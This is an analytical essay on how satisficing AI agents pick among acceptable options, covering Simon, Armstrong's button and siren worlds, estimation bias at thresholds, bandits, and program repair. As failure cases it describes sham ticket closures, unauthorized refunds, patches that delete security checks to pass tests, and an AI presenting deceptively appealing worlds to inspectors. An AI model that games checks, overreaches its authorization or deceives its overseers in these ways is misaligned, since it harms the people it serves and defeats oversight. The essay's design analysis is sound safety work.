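# How a satisficing agent should choose among acceptable options

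## What a success threshold leaves undecided

A satisficing agent looks for an option that meets a set standard, while a maximizing agent takes the option with the highest score. The distinction comes from economics, where it was first used to describe how people and firms decide, and philosophers later took it up as a question about rationality. AI safety researchers care about it because a maximizer whose goal is slightly wrong will pursue that goal as far as it can, whereas a satisficer seems as though it would stop well before that point.

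A success threshold usually leaves many acceptable options, but the agent can carry out only one, so it needs some other way to choose among them.

Let X be the set of options open to an agent and u(x) its estimate of how well option x succeeds. The threshold, t, is the lowest estimated success the agent will accept. The acceptance test is the procedure for checking whether an option meets the threshold, and it can be wrong. The options that meet the threshold make up the acceptable set, {x in X : u(x) ≥ t}. Except for exact ties, a maximizer's behaviour follows from u alone. A satisficer's behaviour follows from u and t only if the acceptable set has a single member. If it has more, the agent also needs a selection rule to pick one.

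### Simon's satisfactory alternative

The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which tried to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory with a more realistic decision-maker. Economic man can attach a pay-off to every possible outcome, rank the pay-offs and compute which action leads to the highest. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. His main simplification was to give each outcome one of two values, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might treat any price over $15,000 as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call that boundary the aspiration level, and it corresponds to the threshold t.

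The decision procedure then has two steps. The agent looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, and then for an action whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. This can save a great deal of computation. Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions. He estimated that there were about 10^24 legal variations over the next sixteen moves, but found that examining fewer than 100 was enough. He also compared the method to linear programming, in which checking that a plan meets a list of inequalities is a different task from finding the best plan that meets them. A satisficer treats the pay-off as one more inequality to meet. Simon introduced the word a year later, in a 1956 paper where he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize".

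Simon himself raised the objection that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. One of his answers was that the seller may never have both offers at once, because offers can arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

In *Rationality within Reason*, David Schmidtz (1992) found it hard to see why anyone would choose a lower-ranked option, however satisfactory, when the options already lie side by side in a clear ranking. He thought satisficing makes sense as a stopping rule in a search. A satisficer walking down a cafeteria line takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while an optimizer continues until she reaches the end of the line or runs out of time. A subtler optimizer stops when the chance of finding something better, multiplied by the utility of finding it, falls below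 the utility she would lose by looking further. She might stop at the same meal as the satisficer, but she needs information about the odds and value of what lies further along, which the satisficer can do without.

Saving search effort is only one reason for an artificial agent to satisfice. Software can often generate a few dozen plans and score them all with little computation, which is the static situation in which Schmidtz saw little point in settling for less. A designer who still wants the agent to settle for less usually distrusts the score. If u only roughly measures what people want, the options with the very highest values of u may owe their scores to errors in u.

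Simon knew that his procedure could end with no satisfactory action or with several, and he proposed two supplements for the second case. The first was to take whichever satisfactory alternative the decision-maker examines first. This is well defined for the house seller, because the market supplies the order of the offers. It is much less well defined for a chess player with two forced mates available, and Simon admitted that there was "no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined". The second supplement was to let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, which would tend to leave roughly one option. This is plausible as psychology, but it is a poor design for an agent whose score nobody quite trusts, because a threshold that keeps rising until one option remains will leave the option that a maximizer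 would have taken.

### Armstrong's button

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued against relying on satisficing for safety, on the grounds that a threshold does not determine a unique choice. He had earlier described a satisficer that turns itself into a maximizer, but the newer argument does not depend on this and applies to an agent defined only by its threshold.

In Armstrong's example, an agent's utility grows with the square of the number of paperclips it makes. Armstrong added deliberately odd terms for enormous numbers of paperclips: an exponential bonus after 10^100, a logarithmic one after 10^1000, and a tiny reward for human frowns after 10^10000. These terms should not matter, because the agent is a satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 expected utility. In one minute it will be able to press a button that makes a single paperclip, which is enough to meet that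 threshold.

The agent will press the button, but it could do many other things as well. It could spend the minute rewriting itself into a dedicated button-presser, or write a very long piece of fan fiction first. It could escape, send out a subagent to convert the universe into some other material, and then press the button. It could also rewrite itself to maximize paperclips, or almost anything else. Pressing the button will probably raise or lower an arbitrary function v slightly, even if v has no connection with paperclips, so either an agent that maximizes v or one that maximizes −v will have a reason to press it. All of these options yield the paperclip and clear 0.5, so the threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer the low-impact ones.

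Readers objected that the example misuses the word "utility". In decision theory, a utility function already covers everything the agent cares about, including its time and effort. They argued that an agent with such a function would write fan fiction only if it gained something by doing so, and that a so-called satisficer is really a maximizer whose utility levels off while other wants compete for its attention. The objection is right about utility in that sense, but it does not fix the design. An agent whose utility merely levels off still prefers more to less, so it is a maximizer. If the curve goes completely flat at the threshold, the agent is indifferent among all the options that are certain to reach it, and the cream cheese outcome is possible again. To avoid this, the function must include terms for effort, disturbance and so on, which then determine the choice. Somebody has to write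 those terms in. Armstrong likewise concluded that any behaviour we want from a satisficer beyond meeting the threshold has to be put in deliberately.

According to his follow-up post, *Defining a limited satisficer*, people tend to imagine an agent that does the minimum needed to reach its goal, disturbs the rest of the world no more than it must, and would rather miss its goal than make a mess. This picture adds at least two standards to the bare definition, one for effort and one for side effects, and neither follows from a threshold on paperclips.

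A commenter, Vaniver, replied under the post with a more traditional specification. It has three parts: a function u that scores solutions, a threshold u₀, and a proposal sequence that fixes the order in which the agent considers solutions. The agent stops at the first solution with u(x) ≥ u₀, so the three parts together determine which solution it returns. This agrees with Armstrong more than it contradicts him, since his agent has the first two parts but lacks a proposal sequence, for which Simon had no theory.

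### Picking and choosing

A proposal sequence is one way to complete the design. Four selection rules come up again and again:

- First found: the agent takes the first acceptable option that it tests.
- Uniformly random: the agent draws one option from the acceptable set, with the same probability for each.
- Least effort: the agent takes the acceptable option that costs it the least time or work.
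- Least impact: the agent takes the acceptable option that changes the world least, measured against a stated baseline.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew a distinction in 1977 that separates the first two rules from the last two. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes their definition in *Picking vs. Choosing*: people choose when "the differences in one's preferences" over the alternatives determine which one they take. They pick when their preferences are symmetrical and no reason favours one alternative over another. Some years later, in *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gave the example of a bowl of candies that all look the same. You may take only one, you would rather have one than none, and you have no reason to take any particular candy over the others. She added that the stakes can be high, because picking is defined by the balance of reasons.

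An agent that takes the first acceptable option, or a random one, is picking, while one that ranks the acceptable options by a secondary criterion, such as effort or impact, is choosing. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, makes finer distinctions, listing picking, randomizing, deferring and judging as separate ways to proceed when the known reasons don't single out an option. For software, deferring would most naturally mean showing the acceptable options to a person and waiting.

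The candy example is misleading in one respect. The person at the bowl is indifferent because the candies are alike as far as she can tell, but a satisficing agent treats its acceptable options as alike because they all passed the same test, which may have measured only one number. Hardly anyone would be indifferent between an outcome where the button is pressed and one where the button is pressed and the universe is made of cream cheese. When acceptable options differ in ways that matter to somebody, a rule that picks leaves those differences to luck or to the order of search, while a rule that chooses accounts only for the differences that its secondary criterion measures.

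### Six plans for a hundred tickets

A smaller case shows the same thing with numbers that are easier to check. A company asks a software agent to clear a backlog of 100 customer support tickets, and the agent knows of six plans. The figures are made up. Effort is the agent's working time, and impact is the number of messages sent plus the number of changes made to customers' accounts.

| Plan | Tickets closed | Customers who confirm a solution | Minutes of effort | Impact (messages sent plus account changes) |
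|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Answer every ticket | 94 | 92 | 60 | 94 |
| B. Merge duplicates and answer | 97 | 93 | 45 | 70 |
| C. Draft answers for staff to send | 91 | 90 | 30 | 91 |
| D. Mark everything closed without answering | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E. Refund every customer unasked and close | 99 | 95 | 2 | 198 |
| F. Answer half | 50 | 48 | 30 | 50 |

Plans A, B and C are all reasonable ways to do the job. F is honest work that stops too early. D is a sham because every ticket shows as closed but no customer has heard anything. Under E, nearly all the customers confirm that their problem is solved, but the agent gives away the company's money without authorization.

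Test 1 accepts any plan that closes 90 or more tickets, so A, B, C, D and E pass. Test 2 accepts any plan after which 90 or more customers confirm a solution, so A, B, C and E pass, C with exactly 90. Test 2 is clearly better because it rejects D, the sham. It does not rule out the refunds, because it measures only how many customers are satisfied, not whether the agent was allowed to satisfy them that way.

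A maximizer using the measure behind Test 1 picks D, which closes all 100 tickets. With the better measure behind Test 2, it picks E, which gets 95 confirmations against 93 for the runner-up, B. D is a fraud and E is an expensive overreach, so the maximizer doesn't do what the company had in mind under either measure.

Under either test, a satisficer might at least settle on A, B or C. But D is also acceptable under Test 1, and E is acceptable under both. Whatever the figures, the option with the highest score clears any threshold that some option clears. A satisficer that uses the same score as a maximizer can therefore always choose what the maximizer would.

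Moving the threshold does not help. Suppose the company finds that too many plans pass Test 1 and raises the threshold, much as Simon's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options come easily. At 95 closed tickets, A and C drop out. At 98 only D and E are left, and at 100 only D. Under Test 2, a threshold of 94 confirmations leaves only E. Schmidtz warned that a satisficer can have wildly immoderate ideas of what counts as satisfactory, and here such a satisficer is left with the plans the company would most like to avoid. Lowering the threshold to 48 admits F under either test but still keeps E. E scores higher than A, B, C and F on both tests, so no minimum number of closed tickets or confirmed solutions can admit any of the honest plans while excluding the refunds.

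## Checking that an option really clears the threshold

The counts in the ticket example were exact. Under plan C, 90 customers confirmed a solution, and Test 2 used that number. An agent that has to choose before it acts has only forecasts, and when the forecast is 90, the actual count may be 80 or 95. Even if forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, the errors don't cancel out among the options that pass, because an option is more likely to pass when its forecast is too high.

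### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for a decision-maker who takes the option with the highest estimate. In its example, three alternatives are each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Although each estimate is unbiased, the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever takes that alternative expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. With 30 worthless alternatives, the highest estimate would average about 2.04.

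The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler reported in 2006. They published a correction in 2007 after learning of an error in their simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average, up from the 0.22 originally reported. At two standard deviations apart, the corrected average is 0.21, up from 0.05.

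### The same curse at a threshold

Marks (2013) argued in *The Satisficer's Curse* that anyone who chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold will systematically overvalue it, even without looking for the highest estimate. Marks considered this effect more general than the optimizer's curse.

A small model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an option's true value v and the error e are independent, and both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent's estimate is u = v + e, and the agent accepts any option with an estimate of 2 or more.

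The variances add, so the estimates have variance 2 and standard deviation √2. The threshold is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, and 7.9% of options pass. The mean of a standard normal variable above a cut-off a is φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. For this threshold, that is 0.1468/0.0786 ≈ 1.87 standard deviations, so the options that pass have a mean estimate of about 2.64.

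True value and error have the same spread, so on average each contributes half of any estimate. An option estimated at u has an expected true value of u/2. The accepted options therefore have a mean true value of about 1.32, well below the threshold of 2 that they all appeared to meet.

An option with true value v passes the test with probability Φ(v − 2). Weighting this by the density of v and integrating from 2 upwards gives 0.0145, and dividing by the 0.0786 that pass shows that 18% of passing options truly reach 2. Out of 10,000 options, about 228 truly reach 2 and about 786 pass, but only 145 do both. The other 641 that pass are false acceptances, with true values below 2. There are so many because mediocre options vastly outnumber excellent ones, so even the small fraction that pass by luck is a large number of options.

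A lower threshold does less harm. At a threshold of 0, accepted options have a mean estimate of 1.13 and a mean true value of 0.56, so the agent still overestimates them by a factor of two, but their mean true value is above the threshold. In this model, the mean true value of accepted options falls below the threshold once the threshold exceeds about 0.87. A designer should worry most when the threshold is high relative to the value of the options the proposal generator usually produces.

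### What the selection rules do with the error

If the agent picks at random from the acceptable set, it gets the average result: an estimate of 2.64, a true value of 1.32 and a shortfall of 1.32 between them. (The last two numbers agree only because true value and error have the same spread.)

If the agent instead takes the option with the highest estimate, the shortfall grows. With ten accepted options in this model, the highest estimate averages about 3.69 and that option's true value averages about 1.85, so the shortfall is also about 1.85. The agent still does better than with a random pick, whose true value averages about 1.32.

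At the other extreme, an agent could take the option closest to the threshold, which is roughly how people imagine a satisficer doing just enough. *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* (2025) treats finding the option nearest a threshold as an objective in its own right, although it defines nearness by the true mean. When estimates are noisy, this rule is the worst of those considered so far. An option with an estimate of exactly 2 has an expected true value of 1 and only an 8% chance of truly reaching 2. Yet its shortfall of 1 is the smallest of the three, so average disappointment is a poor way to compare selection rules.

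Choosing the option with the highest estimate works well only if the errors in the estimates are well behaved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments that optimized AI models against a learned score and checked them with a second score that stood in for the truth. If normal, independent noise were the only problem, the true score would keep rising with the learned one, only more slowly. In the experiments it did not always keep rising, so there was some other kind of error. Errors of that kind give designers a reason to make an agent satisfice.

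So far all options have had the same error. In practice some kinds of option are much harder to judge than others, and a selection rule that favours one kind takes on that kind's error rate. The same effect occurs in statistics, where researchers often pay attention only to results that pass a significance test. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that such results are exaggerated by a greater proportion when a study has less power, meaning less chance of detecting a real effect.

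Suppose half of the proposals are easy to judge, with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and half are hard to judge, with an error of standard deviation 2. The true values have the same distribution in both halves, and the threshold is still 2.

| Kind of option | Share that pass | Mean true value of those that pass | Share of those that truly reach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to judge | 3.7% | 1.96 | 45% |
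| Hard to judge | 18.6% | 0.64 | 7% |

The hard-to-judge options make up 83% of the acceptable set because large errors push more of their estimates above the threshold. A uniformly random pick will usually be one of them. If an agent prefers quick plans, its results will depend on whether those plans happen to be easy to judge, and any error in measuring effort or impact adds to the problem.

A rule can also favour options that the agent has tested more often. In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) score each option by n(E − R), where n is the number of trials, E the average reward and R the required level. With R = 0.3, an option that averaged 0.4 over seven trials scores 0.7, while one that averaged 0.6 over two trials scores 0.6. The agent chooses the first, despite its lower average, because the second is more likely to be what they call "spuriously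 satisfactory". When no option meets the level, all scores are negative and the same formula favours options the agent has rarely tried. They proved that, as long as some option truly exceeds R, the agent eventually chooses only such options.

### Correcting the test, and what it costs

Smith and Winkler proposed that the agent treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior expectation about similar options. If the prior mean is m, the agent corrects an estimate u to m + k(u − m), where k is the variance of the true values divided by the total variance of the estimates. In the model, k is ½ and m is 0, so the agent halves every estimate.

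If all the options have the same prior and the same error, this shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so a maximizer still chooses the same one. A satisficer's choice changes because the threshold doesn't shrink with the estimates, and an option now needs a raw estimate of 4 to have an expected value of 2.

A safety margin has much the same effect without the arithmetic. The agent keeps its raw estimates but requires them to exceed 2 by a set amount. That margin must be at least about 1.54 for the true values of accepted options to average 2. Alternatively, the agent could use a second test with an independent error of the same size, which it needs to run only on options that passed the first. The results below are for 10,000 options, of which 228 truly reach 2.

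| Acceptance test | Options that pass | Of those, truly reach 2 | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of at least 2 | 786 | 145 (18%) | 1.32 |
| Two independent estimates of at least 2 | 231 | 95 (41%) | 1.86 |
| Estimate of at least 3.54 (margin) | 61 | 30 (50%) | 2.00 |
| Shrunken estimate of at least 2 | 23 | 14 (61%) | 2.21 |

Shrinkage gives the most reliable acceptable set, but it rejects 214 of the 228 good options. An agent that starts with only a few dozen proposals will usually accept none. The second test keeps far more of the good options but requires 786 extra measurements. Its accepted options still average a little less than 2, so an agent that needs the average to reach 2 has to add a small margin to the threshold.

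Shrinkage also requires a prior. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) proves that once an estimate has passed a significance test, the same data provide no unbiased estimate of the true mean. The correction has to come from fresh data or outside knowledge, such as a record of how earlier options turned out. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version of shrinkage reduced bias more than existing methods did, in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. But an agent that has just begun to produce a new sort of plan has no record of how earlier ones turned out.

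The right margin also depends on the prior. For the marginal option to be worth t on average, its raw estimate has to reach m + (t − m)/k, so the margin grows as typical proposals get worse relative to the threshold. Rasmusen (1992) similarly concluded that when managers' estimates of innovations are noisy and a random innovation would be worse than the status quo, firms should reject any innovation that doesn't look substantially better than what they have. By the same argument, more successful firms should set a higher bar.

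Both arguments assume that a higher estimate is reliable evidence of a higher true value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined what happens as the threshold rises without limit, and noted that their set-up could describe a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. If the errors are independent of the true values and have light tails, so that extreme errors are very rare, the expected true value also rises without limit. If the errors have heavy tails and the true values do not, the expected true value falls back to the average of all options, because almost all the options with enormous estimates have enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores that two open-source reward models give to text. One model's scores looked light-tailed on random text. The other's looked light-tailed on text from a language model, but the result on random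 text was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues thought that independence probably fails in practice.

If errors aren't independent of true values, a margin can do harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) constructed a case in which the options with the smallest true values tend to have the largest errors. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted options falls to zero, the lowest value possible. Plan D, the sham in the ticket example, combines a small true value with a large error, which is why it was the last plan left as the threshold for closed tickets rose.

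A second test helps catch such options only if its errors differ from the first test's. Counting the closed tickets again would give 100 for plan D every time, just as a coding agent that reruns a faulty test suite repeats the suite's errors. Asking the customers would reveal the problem with plan D, but neither test would detect plan E's refunds.

### Requiring confidence as well as a level

The remedies so far assume a fixed amount of evidence. An agent that can test the same option repeatedly can instead keep testing until it is sure enough. Researchers study this with multi-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown, and learns about an arm only by trying it.

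Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, split the satisficing standard into "satisfaction", the required level of reward, and "sufficiency", the required confidence that the chosen arm meets that level. An agent that tolerates a probability δ of being wrong can stop exploring once its arm meets the level with probability at least 1 − δ, while an agent that requires certainty never stops exploring.

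Reverdy and colleagues cite a bound under which certifying that an arm is within ε of the best one takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² trials. Greater confidence requires relatively few additional trials, because δ appears inside a logarithm, but halving the tolerance ε quadruples the number of trials. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026), which concerns assigning radio beams to users, has a similar inverse-square term for the gap between unsatisfactory assignments and the rest.

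Suppose the agent in the model above wants to be 90% sure that an option truly reaches 2. With a single measurement, it would need an estimate of about 5.8, which only one option in 50,000 produces. With repeated independent measurements, an option whose true value is 2.5 will typically qualify after about 14, while one whose true value is 2.1 needs about 200. Options that only just meet the standard therefore take many measurements to approve, and a designer may prefer to let the agent give up on them.

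Some later algorithms build the re-testing into the search. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) presents one for problems where trying an arm also uses up a limited budget. In each round, a standard learning algorithm proposes a candidate, and the agent tries it a set number of further times and keeps it only if it passes a test based on confidence bounds. A candidate below the threshold may look good at first, but it is unlikely to keep looking good over many more trials.

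An agent's confidence that an option clears the threshold can also become outdated. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) studies satisficing regret, the total amount by which an agent's chosen arms fall short of the threshold, when rewards change from one period to the next. Earlier work had shown that this total can stay below a fixed number however long the agent runs, provided that at least one arm is strictly better than the threshold and the rewards never change. The assumption of unchanging rewards is doubtful for an agent that reuses an approved plan for months, so an approval should probably have an expiry date.

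Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, found that exploration doesn't settle when no option meets the required level, and that adjusting the level in response to the evidence reduced the losses. They also show that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's rule amounts to shrinking each estimate towards the required level. Shrinking an estimate of 2.6 towards a threshold of 2 can never bring it below 2, so the rule affects which accepted option the agent prefers but not which options it accepts. To remove false acceptances, the agent has to shrink estimates towards what such options are usually worth, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy.

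### Re-measuring a sample

An auditor can detect the problem without knowing the prior or the size of the errors. She draws a random sample of accepted options, measures each again with an error independent of the first, and compares the new average with the recorded one. In the model, the recorded estimates average 2.64 and the new ones will average about 1.32. A sample of 25 options gives a standard error of roughly 0.25, small enough to make the gap obvious.

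The new average is an unbiased estimate of what the sampled options are worth, because the auditor didn't use the new measurements to select them. She should be more careful with the share that pass a second time, which can overstate how many are truly acceptable. In the model, 29% pass again but only 18% truly reach 2, because some options worth less than 2 are measured too high both times.

Medical research has gone through something like this audit on a large scale. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that when a clinical trial of median power reaches significance, it overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. According to the paper, this exaggeration explains much of the disappointment when researchers repeat such trials.

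It helps to re-measure two samples, one from all the options that passed and one from the options the agent carried out. The first shows how good the acceptance test is. If the second does worse, the selection rule favours options that the test overrates. Breaking both samples down by kind of option will often show which kinds are overrated. In the example with two kinds, the easy-to-judge options score about 0.5 lower when re-measured, and the hard-to-judge ones about 2.6 lower.

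## Taking the first acceptable option: search order and the source of proposals

The first-found rule is the simplest of the four because the agent never compares acceptable options. Simon's house seller follows it, and so does a language-model system that retries until its answer passes a check. Because the agent stops at the first acceptable option, the result depends heavily on where the options come from and the order in which they appear.

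Vaniver's specification, in the comments on *Defining a limited satisficer*, amounts to a short algorithm:

1. Take the next proposal. If there are none left, stop and report that nothing was acceptable.
2. Compute its score.
3. If the score is at least t, return the proposal and stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The proposal generator produces the sequence of proposals, and it can be a fixed list, a random draw, a search program, or other people sending in offers. Vaniver pointed out that the sequence can contain randomness, which gives the agent a distribution over solutions instead of one predictable solution. The next proposal can also depend on how earlier ones scored.

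### A fixed order acts as a preference

Suppose proposals arrive in descending order of some quantity v, and the agent takes the first acceptable one. Any other acceptable option comes later in the list, so its v is no higher. The accepted option therefore has the highest v of all the acceptable options, although the agent never computed v and may have no representation of it.

In the ticket example, changing only the order gives these results:

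| Order in which the agent tests the plans | Accepted under Test 1 | Accepted under Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | A (answer every ticket) | A (answer every ticket) |
| Reverse alphabetical | E (refund everyone) | E (refund everyone) |
| Fewest minutes of effort first | D (close without answering) | E (refund everyone) |
| Most tickets closed first | D (close without answering) | E (refund everyone) |
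| Fewest tickets closed first | C (draft answers for staff) | C (draft answers for staff) |

Alphabetical order gives a good result by luck. If someone had labelled the refund plan A, the agent would have refunded everyone.

An agent that tests plans in descending order of score chooses the same plan a maximizer would, so the threshold doesn't affect its choice. Under Test 1, it tests Plan D first whether the company asks for 50 closed tickets or 100. An agent that tests plans in ascending order chooses the one that passes the threshold by the smallest margin, which is a poor choice when the scores are noisy.

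Any order is the descending order of some v, since one can always define v as minus the position in the list, so the result is harmless by itself. It matters when the order tracks something with consequences. In the ticket example, the two plans that use the fewest resources do so because they skip the work, and an agent that tests plans in order of resource use would try them first. This order seems economical, and some designers choose it on purpose.

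Sometimes people with a stake in the result control the order. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where language-model agents shop for customers and other agents sell for businesses. The shopping agents were supposed to get their customers the best outcome, but all the models tested were strongly biased towards the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as quality. Here v is the seller's speed of reply, which a seller can raise without improving the product.

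### Independent draws reproduce the generator

Now suppose each proposal is drawn independently from a base distribution P, which gives the probability of each option being proposed before the agent rejects any. Let α be the probability that a draw passes the test. The agent returns an acceptable option x on the k-th draw if the first k − 1 draws fail the test and the next draw is x, which has probability (1 − α)^(k−1) P(x). Summing over all k, the agent returns x with probability P(x)/α.

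If an agent samples options from a generator and takes the first acceptable one, its choices follow the generator's distribution, conditional on acceptance. The test removes the options that fail and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. If the generator produces one acceptable plan ten times as often as another, the agent will carry it out ten times as often. The agent needs 1/α draws on average, where α is the probability that a draw is acceptable.

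Two made-up generators for the ticket example show how much this matters. One imitates what support staff usually do and proposes plans A to F with probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20%, 1%, 1% and 18%. Developers trained the other to close tickets quickly, and it proposes the same plans with probabilities of 3%, 4%, 2%, 60%, 30% and 1%.

| Generator and test | Honest plan (A, B or C) | D, the sham | E, the refunds |
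|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates staff, Test 1 | 97.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Imitates staff, Test 2 | 98.8% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Trained for speed, Test 1 | 9.1% | 60.6% | 30.3% |
| Trained for speed, Test 2 | 23.1% | 0% | 76.9% |

With the first generator, even the bad test gives a good plan nearly every time. With the second, switching to the better test eliminates the sham but more than doubles the share of refunds, because D's former probability is divided among the remaining acceptable plans in proportion to their original probabilities.

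A high threshold can undo the advantage of the generator that imitates staff. If the company demands 98 closed tickets, only D and E pass. This generator proposes one of them about once in 50 draws, and the agent keeps drawing until it does.

### When the generator does the optimizing

In both results, the agent stops searching as soon as a proposal passes the acceptance test, but it can only stop between proposals. If the generator runs its own search before submitting a proposal, that optimization is already finished when the test runs.

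In the noisy model used earlier for false acceptances, with a threshold of 2, the first accepted draw has an average estimate of 2.64. If the generator instead draws 1,000 options and submits only the one with the highest estimate, the submitted estimates average about 4.6, and practically all of them would pass even with a threshold of 3. The agent still takes the first acceptable option it tests, but as a whole it now behaves like a maximizer over 1,000 options.

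Generators that learn from rejection fall in between. If each proposal is a variation on the best one so far, the agent is running a hill-climbing search that stops early. Another reader of Armstrong's post said that most ways of building a satisficer amount to an optimization algorithm with a different stopping condition, and so may share some of an optimizer's drawbacks. Such a search ends just above the threshold if its steps are small, but a large step can take it well beyond.

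A learned generator can also drift between tasks if developers retrain it on the proposals that the agent accepted. If the test always gives the same verdict on the same option, retraining reduces the number of draws needed but doesn't change what the agent returns, since conditioning on the same event twice is the same as conditioning on it once. But if the test is noisy and passes option x with probability a(x), then after n rounds of retraining the generator proposes x with probability proportional to P(x)·a(x)^n, assuming that it reproduces its training data exactly. As n grows, the proposals concentrate on the options most likely to pass. For example, if an honest plan starts at 99% of proposals and passes 80% of the time, while a sham plan starts at 1% and always passes, the generator will propose the sham more often than the honest plan after 21 rounds.

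Armstrong described the extreme case in 2014, in a thought experiment where people ask a hostile superintelligent AI to design future worlds, then inspect the designs and approve the ones they like. Constraints force the AI to carry out each step honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to present. It will present what Armstrong called a siren world, which looks irresistible on inspection and contains as much hidden misery as the AI can fit in. The AI can hide a lot, because a future world is far more complicated than any set of inspection criteria. In terms of the ordering result, v is the harm done, and the first proposal is the most harmful acceptable option.

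Armstrong then removed the AI from the scenario. Siren worlds are possible even if nobody designs them, so an unrestricted search for the world that looks best on inspection could still find one. It could also find a "marketing world", which hides no malice but is so heavily optimized to look good that it may be terrible in other ways.

Armstrong's main remedy was to search less hard, for instance by picking at random among the worlds people would judge good. A reader suggested taking the first acceptable world, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than optimizing over a limited random sample. The conditioning result explains why. Armstrong supposed that one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. If draws are independent, the first world to pass has a chance of about 10^−20 of being one of the bad ones, however long the search takes. An agent that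 drew 10^130 worlds and kept the best-looking one would have about 10^10 bad ones in its sample and would almost certainly choose one. The proportions are invented, and the argument relies on siren worlds being much rarer than acceptable ones under the generator's actual distribution.

Another reader objected that accepting a lower standard on one measure doesn't improve a random world in the respects the measure leaves out. I think this is the most useful objection for a designer.

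 Whatever the test doesn't measure, the accepted option inherits from the generator.

This is also the best argument for a modest generator. Let H be any set of options that people would regret. With independent draws, the agent carries out an option in H with probability at most P(H)/α. If the generator rarely proposes such options and the test is fairly easy to pass, the agent will rarely carry one out, even if the test rejects none of them. For the generator that imitates staff, H consists of plans D and E, which have a combined probability of 2%. Under Test 1, α is 82%, so the bound is 2.4%. At the threshold of 98 tickets, α is 2%, so the bound rises to 100% and gives no protection.

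Armstrong's example of a modest generator was 25 yes-or-no decisions about the future. They give 2^25, or about 33.5 million, possible worlds, few enough that a siren world is unlikely to be among them. He added that if the decisions are about which AIs to switch on, none of those AIs may itself be optimizing for the inspection criteria. Otherwise, a short list of options can contain the result of an enormous search.

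### What happened in program repair

Automated program repair has applied the first-found rule to real software for years. A repair system receives a faulty program and a suite of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It generates candidate patches and tries them until one passes the whole suite. Researchers call a patch that passes "plausible" and reserve "correct" for one that fixes the defect, so a plausible but incorrect patch is a false acceptance.

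Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches from three such systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. They also built a fourth, Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali tries three kinds of change in a fixed order: forcing a branch to go one way, inserting an early return, and deleting a statement. It accepts a patch if it passes the tests.

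| System | Defects considered | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | not applicable | 27 | 3 |

Faulty acceptance tests caused much of the drop from reported to plausible. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code, not that its output was right. For the PHP interpreter, the set-up ran the test script on the patched interpreter, so a patch that broke the interpreter badly enough to crash the script could count as a success.

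The drop from plausible to correct patches comes more from the generators. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. Often only one test covered the broken feature, so a patch that removed the feature passed the test suite, much as plan D clears the backlog by closing every ticket. Some patches removed security checks and reopened known vulnerabilities.

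GenProg was meant to guide its search by breeding programs that pass more and more tests. For most of the defects, however, the original program failed only one test, so a patch either fixed that test or gained nothing. Qi and colleagues concluded that the search could easily degenerate into a random one. In that case the conditioning result applies, and GenProg is most likely to return the passing patches that its generator produces most often.

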